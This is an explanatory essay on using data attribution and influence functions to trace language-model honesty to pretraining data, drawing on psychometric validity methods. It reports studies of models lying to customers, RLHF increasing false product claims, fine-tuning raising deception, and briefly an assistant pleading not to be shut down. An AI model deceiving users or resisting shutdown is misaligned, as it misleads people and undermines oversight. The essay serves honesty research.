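# Can one behavioural test measure what pretraining data contributes to a language model's honesty?

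## Honesty, data attribution and the number that links them

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next word in a vast body of general text. Developers often add midtraining, a shorter stage on selected text, and then post-training, which turns the model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Data attribution is a family of methods for estimating how particular pieces of training text changed the model's behaviour. Researchers have used these methods to trace factual answers, reasoning and toxic language back to training documents, and honesty is an obvious next subject.

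An attribution method requires a numerical score, so a researcher interested in honesty picks a test, T, and scores the model on it. The result is a list of documents that raised the score on T. When people later decide which text to keep for the next training run, they can easily restate this finding as "these documents made the model more honest". That restatement is safe only if T measures honesty and continues to do so when the training data change. Harmlessness raises the same problem, since a toxicity score often stands in for the whole property, and it makes a useful comparison because researchers have studied it more.

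### One kettle, six tests

People use "honesty" to describe several properties of models, and an invented case helps distinguish them. A shop instructs the assistant model on its website to tell customers that a certain electric kettle is dishwasher-safe. The model knows otherwise, in the limited sense that when asked neutrally about such kettles outside the shop, it correctly answers that water would ruin the contacts in the base. But when a customer asks whether the kettle can go in the dishwasher, the model replies, "Yes, it's dishwasher-safe."

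| Property tested | What the test compares | Result for the kettle |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The neutral answer with the facts | Pass |
| Honesty | The reply to the customer with the neutral answer | Fail |
| Truthfulness | The reply to the customer with the facts | Fail |
| Calibration | Stated confidence with how often the model is right, over many replies | One reply cannot settle it |
| Sycophancy | The reply with and without a hint of what the customer thinks | Pass, if the model says "yes" to everyone |
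| Later admission | The answer to "was that true?" with what the model said earlier | Pass, if the model owns up |

Honesty here means saying what one believes and not trying to create beliefs one takes to be false. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) express the core of honesty as the condition that, for every statement S, if the system states S, then it believes S. Truthfulness requires instead that if the system states S, then S is true. Small changes to the kettle story show the difference. If the manufacturer has quietly sealed the contacts, the model's "yes" is true but still dishonest, because the model doesn't believe it. If the model learned from bad web pages that electric kettles can go in the dishwasher, its "yes" is honest but false.

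The implication is also easy to satisfy. A system that states nothing satisfies it, as Evans and colleagues point out, and so does a model that answers "customers love how easy it is to keep clean". That reply fails the fuller definition, because it is meant to leave the customer with a false belief, but it may well pass a test. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), for example, compares statements made under pressure with neutrally elicited beliefs and does not count evasion as lying.

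Calibration is measured over many claims. If a well-calibrated model assigns 90% confidence to each of a hundred claims about kitchenware, about ninety should be right. A model working as a shop assistant could be well calibrated across its whole catalogue and still lie about one kettle.

The sycophancy row is perhaps the hardest to reconcile with using a single test. Sycophancy means shifting an answer towards what the user seems to want to hear, and according to *BASIL* (2025), researchers commonly score it by how often the model switches its answer after the user gives an opinion. The kettle model never switches, because the shop has fixed its answer. It gives the same "yes" to a customer who doubts the dishwasher claim and a customer who hopes it is true, so it gets a perfect score while lying to both. The test can also count a reasonable change of answer as sycophancy. A customer who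 mentions a conversation with the kettle's designer has supplied evidence, and a model that then changes its answer may be updating sensibly. Researchers also have no single agreed test. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) lists five main ways of measuring sycophancy, from personas in the prompt to a bare "Are you sure?", and finds that they rest on different ideas of what it is.

A model that later admits it was dishonest is being honest in the second conversation, but this does not change its dishonesty in the first. The admission is still decent evidence about what happened earlier. When Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o afterwards, without the earlier pressure, its self-reports matched their labels in 83.6% of cases.

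Something close to the kettle case can happen without any instruction to lie. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a Llama-3-8b model act as a shopping assistant, told it privately whether the cheapest item had the feature the customer wanted, and classified what it then told the customer. When the private information listed the feature as missing, the model claimed it anyway in 11.8% of cases. After reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of post-training that rewards replies people rate highly, it did so in 67.9%. The model's beliefs, which Liang and colleagues inferred from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, lost much less accuracy than its statements did, so a test of the beliefs' accuracy alone would have missed most of the change.

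### What attribution estimates

Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) describes attribution as a counterfactual question about how the trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and hence the outputs, would differ if a copy of one training example were added to the dataset. A document can contain the exact sentence a model produced and still have had little causal influence on that output.

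The question "How would the model differ?" doesn't specify what is done to the data. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) separates three versions of this question. Here, θ is the trained parameters, z is a document and f is the target metric, the number whose change the researcher wants to explain.

- Remove the document. Train again without z and take f(θ without z) − f(θ), allowing for the randomness of training.
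- Change its weight. Let z count 1 + ε times instead of once, and take the slope of f with respect to ε at ε = 0.
- Replace the mixture. Train on a corpus with different proportions w′ in place of w, and take f(θ under w′) − f(θ under w).

An estimate for one of these does not support a claim about another. Suppose five hundred websites carry the same page on kettle care. Removing one copy hardly changes f, so each copy's score is near zero, and so is the sum of all five hundred. But removing all the copies might erase the knowledge. A group's effect can therefore differ from the sum of its documents' separate scores, which is why *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) checks straight-line estimates for groups against a full, curved response.

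Thresholds cause a related difficulty. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports on models fine-tuned (trained further after pretraining) on data that included misaligned examples. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct became clearly more deceptive when 2% of the data was misaligned, while Llama3.1-8B-Instruct showed no clear increase until the share reached about 30%. Measuring the slope at 0% misaligned data would have been little help in predicting the Llama model's increase.

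Replacing a mixture changes many documents at once, and under a fixed training budget more of one kind of text means less of another. Order also matters, because text that helped form an ability may add nothing once the model has it, as Matlin and colleagues note. A high score for a past document is therefore not a reason to include more like it next time. They give an example from work on harmlessness, in which Coalson and colleagues used influence scores to find the documents behind toxic output in a small model. Dropping the top-scoring 10% of documents cut toxicity by no more than 10%. Dropping half cut it by 33% but made language modelling noticeably worse. Penalising a small fraction of individual tokens (words or pieces of words) inside the documents worked much better, which shows that the scores were useful but deleting whole documents was the wrong way to use them.

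### The influence formula

Retraining a large model once for every document is far too expensive, so most attribution at this scale estimates the slope. The standard tool is the influence function, a technique from statistics that Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, scaled up to language models with as many as 52 billion parameters. The influence of document z on the metric f is

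I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

and each piece has a fairly concrete meaning.

- L(z, θ) is the model's loss on z, a measure of how badly it predicts the document's words. Its gradient ∇L is a list with one entry per parameter, giving how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases.
- H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average loss over the whole training set. It records how strongly the rest of the data resist a move in each direction. The inverse H⁻¹ turns the pull of one document into an actual movement of the parameters, large where resistance is weak and small where it is strong.
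- ∇f is the gradient of the target metric: how fast f rises as each parameter increases. The raised T (transpose) means that one multiplies it entry by entry with the movement and adds up the results.
- The minus sign is there because training lowers loss, so the parameters move against ∇L.

The formula follows from the fact that the gradient of the training loss is zero at its minimum. Giving z a small extra weight ε moves the minimum to where the gradient of the old loss plus ε∇L is zero. To first order, the parameters move by −εH⁻¹∇L, and multiplying this by ∇f gives the change in f. In a toy model with one parameter, where ∇L = −2, H = 4 and ∇f = 3, the influence is −3 × ¼ × (−2) = 1.5. Adding one copy of z to a training set of 1,000 documents corresponds to ε = 1/1,000, so f should rise by 0.0015.

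Language models don't meet the assumptions behind this derivation. It assumes that training has reached a single lowest point of the loss, but large networks have many such points, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. H may then have no inverse, in which case *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that the formula is undefined. Researchers usually replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix G, which is computed as if the network's outputs were a linear function of its parameters, and add a small constant λ along the diagonal ("damping") so that an inverse always exists.

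The repaired formula measures a somewhat different quantity. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) compared influence estimates with the results of retraining without one example. The two matched well for simple linear models and poorly for neural networks. The paper split the gap into five parts, and three accounted for most of it: real retraining starts from scratch and not from the trained network, damping ties the parameters to their current values, and retraining changes a half-trained network in ways unrelated to the missing example. Errors from the linear approximation and from solving the equations were at least ten times smaller in most networks. The estimates do track the "proximal Bregman response", which is roughly how the trained model's parameters adjust when the weight of z changes, with a penalty for drift in the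 model's other outputs or in the parameters themselves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, likewise reports that the original formulation performs poorly in practice and presents this response as a classical way to repair it.

Large models require further approximations. For a model with 52 billion parameters, G would have 52 billion rows and 52 billion columns. Grosse and colleagues used a compression called EK-FAC, which treats the network's layers as independent and builds each layer's block of G from much smaller matrices. They computed influence only through the multilayer perceptron layers, leaving out the attention layers that move information between words, and they searched only part of the pretraining corpus. They expected their estimates to miss abrupt changes during training, such as the formation of complex circuits. They checked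 the estimates against the proximal Bregman response and left open how well that response captures real training.

### Where the honesty test comes in

All of that concerns how accurately the method estimates a change in f. The formula cannot be used to check whether f has anything to do with honesty, because the test enters it only through ∇f. If a spelling test replaced the honesty test, the same G, document gradients and arithmetic would produce a ranking that looked just as authoritative. This would still be true with better approximations, or if the exact change in f were found by retraining the model for every document.

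Three versions of the kettle test show how a ranking can be wrong even when the arithmetic is right. In the first, the problem is the metric. The formula requires f to vary smoothly with the parameters, and a pass or fail mark on a sampled reply does not. Grosse and colleagues use the log-probability of a fixed reply to a fixed prompt, and for the kettle test that reply might be "No, wash it by hand". A document can raise this log-probability just by making the phrase more familiar.

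Let f be resistance to sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) divides the usual switching rate into two quantities. The lead is how far, in log-probability, the model prefers its own answer to the user's before the user suggests one. The push is how much the user's suggestion reduces that lead. With only "yes" and "no" to choose from, the model switches when the push exceeds the lead. Suppose the lead is 1 and the push is 1.5, so the model switches. If training on more kettle manuals raises the lead to 2 and leaves the push at 1.5, the model keeps its answer. The user's suggestion affects the model exactly as much as before, yet its sycophancy score has improved and the improvement is attributed to the manuals.

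A score for agreement between a model's statements and its beliefs rises when the model stops lying, but also when it comes to believe the lie. Training on web pages that wrongly call electric kettles dishwasher-safe would make the model sincere when it repeats the shop's line, and an attribution method would correctly attribute the higher score to those pages. Evans and colleagues worried about the same problem in training, where a system rewarded both for honesty and for a convenient falsehood has an incentive to believe the falsehood.

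### Pretraining is a hard case

A base model, which has been pretrained but not post-trained, continues text. Given the customer's question, it might write a plausible answer, three more customer questions or a review of the kettle. Many honesty tests are designed for an assistant that can play a role, hold a conversation or look back on what it said. A base model may score close to chance on these tests, and Matlin and colleagues warn that near-chance accuracy limits what attribution can find.

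Multiple choice avoids some of this. Yao and colleagues wrote a question, lettered options and a line such as "I think the answer is B" as plain text, then measured the probability the model gave each letter. They tested 13 checkpoints (saved states of a model at different points in training) from five lineages, each running from a base model to its released descendants. Every base model already deferred to a claim in the prompt, and did so more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. The tendency to drop an answer because the user objects in conversation was largely absent from the base models but present in every post-trained checkpoint. Whether pretraining contributes to sycophancy therefore depends on which of these behaviours f measures.

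Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 741 checkpoints in 30 lineages and got a partly different answer. In most lineages, the models gave way under pressure before post-training began. In OLMo-3 7B, this tendency rose sharply in midtraining, when instruction-style text entered the data. Huang and Cai used moral judgements and wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, whereas Yao and colleagues used factual questions and the model's own answers, and this difference may matter.

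Their more troubling result for attribution is that, after accounting for how models answered without pressure, behaviour during pretraining predicted little about which questions the released model yielded on. For the released Tülu-3 8B, its own checkpoint from the preference-training stage removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, while a sibling trained differently from the same base removed 19%. The base was a better predictor for models that went straight from it to reinforcement learning, removing between 33% and 94% of the error. A base model's average score may therefore be informative about its descendants but of almost no use in predicting which questions they will yield on.

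Post-training comes between the pretraining data and the behaviour people care about. If P is everything post-training does to the parameters, a test of the released assistant measures f(P(θ)), but influence estimates for pretraining data usually trace its effect only as far as θ. In a well-known query from Grosse and colleagues, an assistant pleads not to be shut down. The assistant was a fine-tuned model, but the influence estimates were for pretrained ones. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) is an attempt to extend the calculation across training stages. Post-training can change behaviour substantially. Liang and colleagues compared two shopping assistants with the same pretraining data, and one made false claims about missing features nearly six times as often as the other.

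A document's contribution can even change sign between the base model and the post-trained one. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a series of Olmo-1B models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus a growing share, from none to 25%, of posts from the forum 4chan. The base models became steadily more toxic as that share grew. Li and colleagues then steered the models away from toxicity by shifting their internal activations during text generation. They call this post-training, though it is lighter than the training most assistants go through. Up to a point, the extra toxic data made the steering work better, because models trained on more of it represented toxicity more distinctly, which made it easier to suppress. Attribution on the base model would have listed the 4chan posts as bad for harmlessness, but on the steered model some of them would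 have counted as good for it.

There are three broad views on how to measure honesty. The first is that a single well-chosen test is enough. The second is that honesty needs a set of tests, validated the way psychologists validate theirs, by checking that the tests agree with one another and do not simply track something else. The third is that behaviour alone cannot show honesty, because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. These views differ on three empirical questions: whether honesty tests agree when used to compare models, whether data attribution traces their results to the same documents, and whether their scores move together when the pretraining data changes.

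## The case for relying on one well-chosen test

The case for a single test begins with the influence formula. Its ∇f term must be the gradient of some number, so the formula can only measure a document's contribution to a particular score, not to honesty in general. A researcher who runs six tests gets six rankings of the same documents and still has to decide which documents to keep. Averaging the scores doesn't remove the need to choose a metric. The formula is linear in ∇f, so a document's influence on a weighted average of six scores is the same weighted average of its six separate influences. The average is therefore one more target metric, and the researcher has chosen its weights even if they are equal. On this view, the researcher may as well choose one metric carefully and openly.

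Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025) make the same point about data selection in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*. They argue that every method of selecting pretraining text has a target, though people often leave it unstated. Without a target, nobody could say whether a mathematical proof is better training text than a poem or a news article. DCLM-Baseline, a strong filter, keeps web pages that resemble a set of "high-quality" examples. Its developers chose those examples (posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, plus a collection of instructions and answers) by trying out candidates and comparing benchmark scores, so the benchmarks were indirectly the filter's target.

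Relying on one test also takes less compute. Adding a test to an attribution study changes only ∇f, so researchers can reuse the document gradients, which take most of the work. But checking whether a ranking is any good takes more compute, because researchers have to change the data and train again for each ranking. In *IF-GUIDE*, a study of toxicity, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) used about 74% of their 1,400 GPU hours to train models and 12% to compute influence scores and select text. Selecting training data for several targets at once can also lower average accuracy. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) reports on small models trained on 30 billion tokens each. Accuracy on the targeted benchmarks averaged 49.8% when each model's data served a single benchmark, and 48.5% when six benchmarks shared the same budget. With Mizrahi and colleagues'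 selection method, accuracy fell from 48.8% to 44.4%, slightly below what random text achieved.

The last argument is pragmatic. A score is worth using, whatever its theoretical basis, if it leads people to change the data and the change has the effect they wanted. The work on toxicity is the best example.

### Toxicity: from whole documents to single tokens

Coalson and colleagues took their queries from one benchmark, RealToxicityPrompts, which pairs sentence openings with continuations. An automatic classifier, Detoxify, identified the toxic continuations, and f was their average log-probability. Deleting the documents with the highest influence on f and retraining reduced toxicity little unless they removed half the corpus. Deleting that much raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) by 21% and cut accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage by 13%.

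Part of the trouble was f itself. A toxic continuation is mostly ordinary English, so any document that helps the model with commas and the word "the" makes the continuation more probable. Coalson and colleagues therefore collected non-toxic continuations as well and subtracted one gradient from the other. In the notation of the influence formula, the score of a single token t is

s(t) = −(∇f_toxic − ∇f_safe)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(t, θ)

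This is the old formula with a new target metric, f_toxic − f_safe. Whatever helps both kinds of continuation equally now cancels out.

The score can be applied to individual tokens because a document's loss is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so its gradient, and hence its influence, is also a sum over tokens. If a long page contains one insult, scoring the page as a whole can leave the insult unflagged or flag two thousand harmless words along with it. Coalson and colleagues marked the top 1% of tokens by score, gave priority to documents with a high density of these tokens, added one neighbouring token on each side, and stopped when they had selected 2% of the corpus.

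They also stopped deleting. Their reasoning was that a model can still pick up toxicity from whatever a deletion misses, so they changed the training loss to

L = −Σ log p(ordinary tokens) + λ Σ log p(selected tokens)

With λ = 1, training rewards the model for predicting ordinary tokens and penalises it for giving probability to the selected ones.

Each model continued every prompt 25 times, and its score is the highest toxicity among the 25 continuations, averaged over prompts. The table gives the figures for Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, first with normal training and then with the penalty. AttaQ contains adversarial questions, and BOLD tests for demographic bias. ToxiGen-RoBERTa is a second classifier, built to detect implicit toxicity such as stereotyping.

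| Prompts | Scored by Detoxify | Scored by ToxiGen-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | 0.585 → 0.118 (5.0-fold) | 0.548 → 0.245 (2.2-fold) |
| AttaQ | 0.486 → 0.130 (3.7-fold) | 0.562 → 0.323 (1.7-fold) |
| BOLD | 0.246 → 0.094 (2.6-fold) | 0.171 → 0.063 (2.7-fold) |

The 5.0-fold drop is the least independent of the six, since Detoxify both chose the queries and scored the outputs, and the prompts came from the same benchmark (though not the same examples). Toxicity also fell in the other five cases, including on prompts and with a classifier that weren't used to choose the tokens. The drop was mostly smaller there, but it's still what a defender of the single test would hope to see.

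It is less clear how much of this is due to attribution. For the smaller Pythia-410M, normal training gave a score of 0.57. Removing the documents that Detoxify flagged lowered it to 0.36, while ignoring the tokens that the influence scores selected lowered it to 0.30. The influence scores therefore did modestly better than a plain classifier, with the advantage of selecting tokens rather than whole documents. Penalising those tokens instead of ignoring them lowered the score by a further 0.16, to 0.14. The results also depended heavily on the settings. With λ above 1, training broke down and the models repeated themselves endlessly. The method also raised Pythia-1B's perplexity from 18.7 to 22.2, though applying it later, as fine-tuning of a finished model, avoided nearly all of that increase.

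All six figures concern toxicity. A model that politely explained how to poison someone would score well on all six, so even in the comparison case, the evidence that one test is enough covers only part of harmlessness.

### Choosing data for one test and evaluating on another

Mizrahi and colleagues tried a similar approach on capabilities at a much larger scale, using a method they call benchmark-targeted ranking. They took the practice examples that accompany a benchmark (mostly not its test questions) and a sample of ten million web documents, and turned both into embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar texts near each other. They ranked the documents by similarity to each example and scored each document by its best rank for any example. They then trained a small classifier to recognise high-scoring documents and used it to filter a corpus of trillions of tokens down to its top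 10%. The method uses similarity instead of influence, but it also assumes that text suited to the test will produce the ability people want from the model.

They trained more than 500 models to see how the advantage changed with scale. On ten standard benchmarks, models trained on DCLM-Baseline needed 2.1 times as much compute to reach the same accuracy, and models trained on unfiltered text needed 4.7 times as much.

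Mizrahi and colleagues then chose the data using 39 other benchmarks and evaluated on the original ten. A model with 7 billion parameters averaged 65.0%, compared with 66.5% when the ten were themselves the targets, 64.8% for DCLM-Baseline and 63.3% without filtering. The gain therefore carried over to tests that had no part in the selection. But a collection of 39 benchmarks can hardly be called one test, and when they built it up gradually, going from one benchmark to five did not improve results on the held-out ten, while adding more did.

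Targeting only one benchmark worked less well. In shorter training runs, data was chosen for each of the ten benchmarks separately, and each resulting model was best or tied for best on its own benchmark. But five of the ten models had a lower overall average than the 56.0% achieved with unfiltered text. The model trained on data chosen for WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, scored 27.7% on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam with four options per question, where guessing gives 25%. The model trained on data chosen for MMLU scored 53.0% on that exam. Even when all ten benchmarks were targets, the resulting model in the longer training runs scored lower on the other 39 benchmarks than DCLM-Baseline did, at 44.2% compared with 46.3%.

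In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran a tidier version of this experiment, selecting documents by word counts alone. They used the quantity −Σ Q(w) log P(w), where Q(w) is the share of word w in the target tests and P(w) is its share in the corpus. This quantity is low when the corpus is rich in the tests' vocabulary, and their filter kept the 20% of documents that lowered it most. They used two targets, a suite of seven tests of science and common sense and a separate suite of three. For each selection, they trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters from scratch three times, using different random seeds.

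| Source of text | Data chosen for | Accuracy on the seven tests | Accuracy on the three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM | The seven | 66.26% | 59.44% |
| DCLM | The three | 61.27% | 59.62% |
| DCLM | Nothing (random) | 62.95% | 58.42% |
| FineWeb-Edu | The seven | 64.64% | 53.91% |
| FineWeb-Edu | The three | 61.13% | 54.46% |
| FineWeb-Edu | Nothing (random) | 62.80% | 52.61% |

On the seven tests, the choice of target determines whether data selection helps or harms. Data chosen for the three tests left the models about 1.7 points worse than random data did, while data chosen for the seven left them 1.8 to 3.3 points better. The last column alone would suggest that the target hardly matters, because there both choices beat random text and differ by about half a point at most.

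This would have been hard to predict from the tests' vocabulary. With one more test added to the smaller suite, the two suites' word distributions overlapped about as much as each of the seven tests overlapped with the other six. Kim and colleagues also tried benchmark-targeted ranking with the seven tests as targets. It raised accuracy on those seven, but accuracy on four other tests was 3.1 to 5.2 points lower than with random selection, mostly because of one test that involves predicting a passage's last word.

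The word-count result also raises a problem for the pragmatic argument, because a filter that captures syntax, facts and meaning only as far as word counts reflect them still raised accuracy on its target. A successful data change is therefore weak evidence that a test measures what its name suggests. If phrases like "I'm not certain" raise the score on an honesty test, adding text full of such phrases to the training data may improve the score, and a researcher who checks the result only on that test will see a success.

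### What honesty would need to have in common with these cases

Gains are especially likely to transfer between tests of capabilities. Larger models with more training do better on nearly all these benchmarks, which suggests that the scores share a large common component, and data that strengthen it should help on tests nobody targeted. Even so, data chosen for a narrow target often failed to help on other tests. Researchers have to show whether honesty tests share such a component, and the kettle example gives some reason for doubt, because the shop's model earns a perfect sycophancy score by telling every customer the same lie.

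The common component might also be the wrong one. Suppose a test score is f = h + k, where h is honesty and k is knowledge. A document's influence on the score is then its influence on h plus its influence on k. A kettle manual that adds 3 units to k and nothing to h has an influence of 3. A transcript in which a shop assistant admits that a product lacks a feature adds only 2 units to h, so the manual ranks higher as a source of "honesty". If more knowledgeable models were also more honest, this test could be quite good at comparing models and still rank the documents wrongly.

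People and classifiers can also usually judge toxicity from the text alone, which is harder with honesty. Detoxify could sort about 84,000 continuations into toxic and safe because an insult is an insult whichever model writes it. But whether a false reply such as "Yes, it's dishwasher-safe" is a lie or a mistake depends on what the model believes. An honesty study would therefore need new labels for each model, and training could make those labels wrong. If the model comes to believe the reply, it is no longer a lie, even if the model is just as likely to give it as before.

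This weakens two of the more practical findings about toxicity. Coalson and colleagues saved a great deal of computing, with little loss, by using a model with 160 million parameters to find the toxic tokens for models several times its size. For honesty, the small model may never have learned the fact that the larger model is lying about. It also isn't obvious which tokens to penalise. An insult in the corpus is the same kind of thing as an insult in the output, but a web page that recommends putting kettles in the dishwasher is probably just mistaken, and penalising it would teach the model about kettles rather than honesty.

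Defenders of the single test can reply that the score should take the model's beliefs into account, as MASK does with its neutral questions. The test then needs no fixed labels, and f is still one number, but the result depends on how well the neutral answers reveal what the model believes.

### When one test would be enough

Relying on one test is easiest to justify when the purpose is narrow. If a shop wants its assistant to stop claiming features that products don't have, a test that measures how often the assistant makes such claims in realistic conversations needs no support from other tests, because that rate is what the shop cares about.

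The test can support the broader claim that "these documents made the model more honest" only if its scores track honesty as the training data change. A model trained on data chosen with the test should do better on other honesty tests than one trained on the same amount of random data. Those tests should differ in format and scoring, and nobody should have used them to select the data. The gain should remain on questions the model answers correctly when asked neutrally, since otherwise knowledge could explain it. It should also appear for the kinds and amounts of text that people plan to add or remove, and in the post-trained assistant if the claim is about the assistant.

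Even if one honesty test can stand in for another, the reverse may not hold. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the seven-test suite was a serviceable proxy for the three-test suite, because data chosen for the seven helped on both, but the three-test suite was a bad proxy for the seven.

Researchers can establish these conditions only by running other honesty tests at least once. After that, a single test could suffice for routine use until the training recipe or the kind of data changed substantially. This would still save resources, though less than if the other tests were never needed. A laboratory that ranks data every few weeks could run the full comparison occasionally and the single test in between.

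## The case for validating honesty tests as psychologists validate theirs

Running several honesty tests helps only if researchers know what pattern of results to look for. Two tests may agree because both measure honesty, or because both measure knowledge or skill at multiple choice. Psychologists faced this problem decades earlier, since anxiety and intelligence, like honesty, can't be observed directly, and they developed a procedure for dealing with it. People who think honesty needs a set of tests want AI researchers to adopt that procedure.

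### Construct validity

The simplest way to check a test is to compare its scores with whatever they are supposed to predict. An employer doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, as Cronbach and Meehl (1955) point out in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, but a block test may predict something the employer does care about. The shop in the kettle example can check an honesty test this way, because it can count its assistant's false claims about products.

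Honesty in general has no such count to check a test against. Cronbach and Meehl wrote for cases like this, where no available criterion fully captures the property being tested. They call such a property a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a test score as a measure of it.

Their example is an imaginary test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship.) X might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. It also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and its average is higher in patients with anxiety than in patients with depression. It has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which is evidence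 against the ambition explanation. No single result establishes that X measures anxiety. The case for X is that a theory of anxiety predicts the whole pattern, including the near-zero correlations.

Cronbach and Meehl call the web of predicted relationships a nomological network. One for honesty might include the predictions that scores fall when a prompt gives the model a reason to lie, that they correlate with scores on other honesty tests, and that teaching the model more about kettles doesn't change them. People have to agree on the network before they can agree on whether a test is valid. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can convince one that a test measures aggressiveness and the other that it doesn't. Researchers are likely to disagree about honesty tests in the same way if some count evasion as dishonest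 and others, as in MASK, don't.

Validity also comes in degrees, and correlations can sometimes put bounds on it. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives the proportion of variance that the two tests share, so at least 16% of the creativity test's reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with creative problem-solving in a laboratory, then tentatively at least 36% of its reliable variance reflects creativity. The actual figure would be between 36% and 84%, which is a wide range but more informative than calling the test "valid".

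Experiments also provide evidence about a test's validity. If coaching raises pupils' scores on a test of intellectual ability and their schoolwork improves as well, the higher scores reflect a real change. If only the scores improve, the test is a poor measure of ability. Choosing pretraining text to raise a model's honesty score is a kind of coaching, so it raises the same question of whether the model also becomes more honest outside the test.

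### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

A network of predictions is a demanding idea that gives little practical guidance. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, supplied a more practical scheme. They treat every test as a "trait-method unit", a combination of the trait it is meant to measure and a particular way of measuring it. Both affect the scores. In one early study, ratings of teachers' intelligence and of their voice quality correlated 0.63. The two traits are unlikely to be so closely related, so raters who thought well of a teacher probably gave high marks for everything. Differences in scores that come from how a trait is measured are called method variance.

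A researcher with one trait and several methods can't tell whether the tests also track something else, and a researcher with several traits and one method can't separate similar traits from a shared format. Campbell and Fiske therefore ask for at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods. The correlations among all the tests go into a table with four kinds of entry:

- The reliability diagonal shows how well each test agrees with itself, for instance when researchers repeat it or compare one half of its questions with the other.
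- The validity diagonal holds correlations between tests of the same trait by different methods.
- The heterotrait-monomethod entries are correlations between different traits measured by the same method.
- The heterotrait-heteromethod entries are correlations between tests that share neither trait nor method.

Campbell and Fiske then apply four criteria, in this order.

1. Values on the validity diagonal should be significantly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing. This is convergent validity.
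2. Each of them should be higher than the heterotrait-heteromethod values in its row and column. Two honesty tests should agree with each other better than either agrees with an accuracy test in the other format.
3. Each should also be higher than the heterotrait-monomethod values for the same tests. Sharing a trait should matter more than sharing a format.
4. The pattern of correlations among the traits should be the same whichever methods produced it. If honesty is closer to calibration than to accuracy in one format, it should be closer in the others.

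The last three concern discriminant validity, which means that a test doesn't track what it isn't meant to measure. In *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, a textbook account, Trochim would first check that the reliabilities are the highest values in the table, because a test should correlate with itself more strongly than with anything else.

Few published tests did well by these standards. One of the earliest tables Campbell and Fiske found came from a 1934 study by Kelley and Krey, which measured schoolchildren's courtesy, honesty, poise and "school drive", once by asking classmates and once with a word-association test. The two measures of honesty correlated 0.12. Classmates' ratings of honesty, however, correlated 0.74 with their ratings of courtesy and 0.78 with their ratings of school drive, almost as high as the honesty ratings' reliability of 0.80. The classmates seem to have judged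 mostly whether they approved of a child.

When two tests of a trait disagree, Campbell and Fiske suggest that neither test may measure the trait, that only one may, or that the trait may not be a single thing. The third explanation is plausible for honesty, because the kettle model could pass some tests and fail others even if none of them were badly made.

### An invented matrix for honesty and accuracy

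Suppose a researcher gives 100 language models four tests, one of honesty and one of accuracy in each of two formats. The formats are multiple choice (MC) and pressured dialogue (D), in which the model talks to a customer and a shop wants it to make a sale. The honesty questions in the dialogue are about claims the shop wants the model to make. The accuracy questions are about facts in which neither the shop nor the customer has a stake. The numbers below are invented. Reliabilities are in brackets, and the validity diagonal is in bold.

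| | Honesty MC | Accuracy MC | Honesty D | Accuracy D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty MC | (0.80) | | | |
| Accuracy MC | 0.70 | (0.90) | | |
| Honesty D | **0.25** | 0.15 | (0.50) | |
| Accuracy D | 0.55 | **0.65** | 0.20 | (0.80) |

The correlations 0.70 and 0.20 join different traits measured in the same format, while 0.55 and 0.15 join tests that share neither trait nor format. Applying the criteria gives this:

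| Criterion | Honesty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The two formats agree | Weak: 0.25 | Pass: 0.65 |
| Agreement is higher than between tests sharing neither trait nor format | Fail: 0.25 against 0.55 and 0.15 | Pass: 0.65 against 0.55 and 0.15 |
| Agreement is higher than between traits within a format | Fail for MC (0.25 against 0.70), narrow pass for D (0.25 against 0.20) | Narrow fail for MC (0.65 against 0.70), pass for D (0.65 against 0.20) |
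| The pattern among traits is the same throughout | Needs at least three traits | Needs at least three traits |

The multiple-choice honesty test mostly measures accuracy. It correlates 0.55 with an accuracy test that isn't multiple-choice, more than twice its correlation with the other honesty test. A shared format could explain the 0.70 correlation between the two multiple-choice tests, since some models are better at picking letters, but it can't explain the 0.55.

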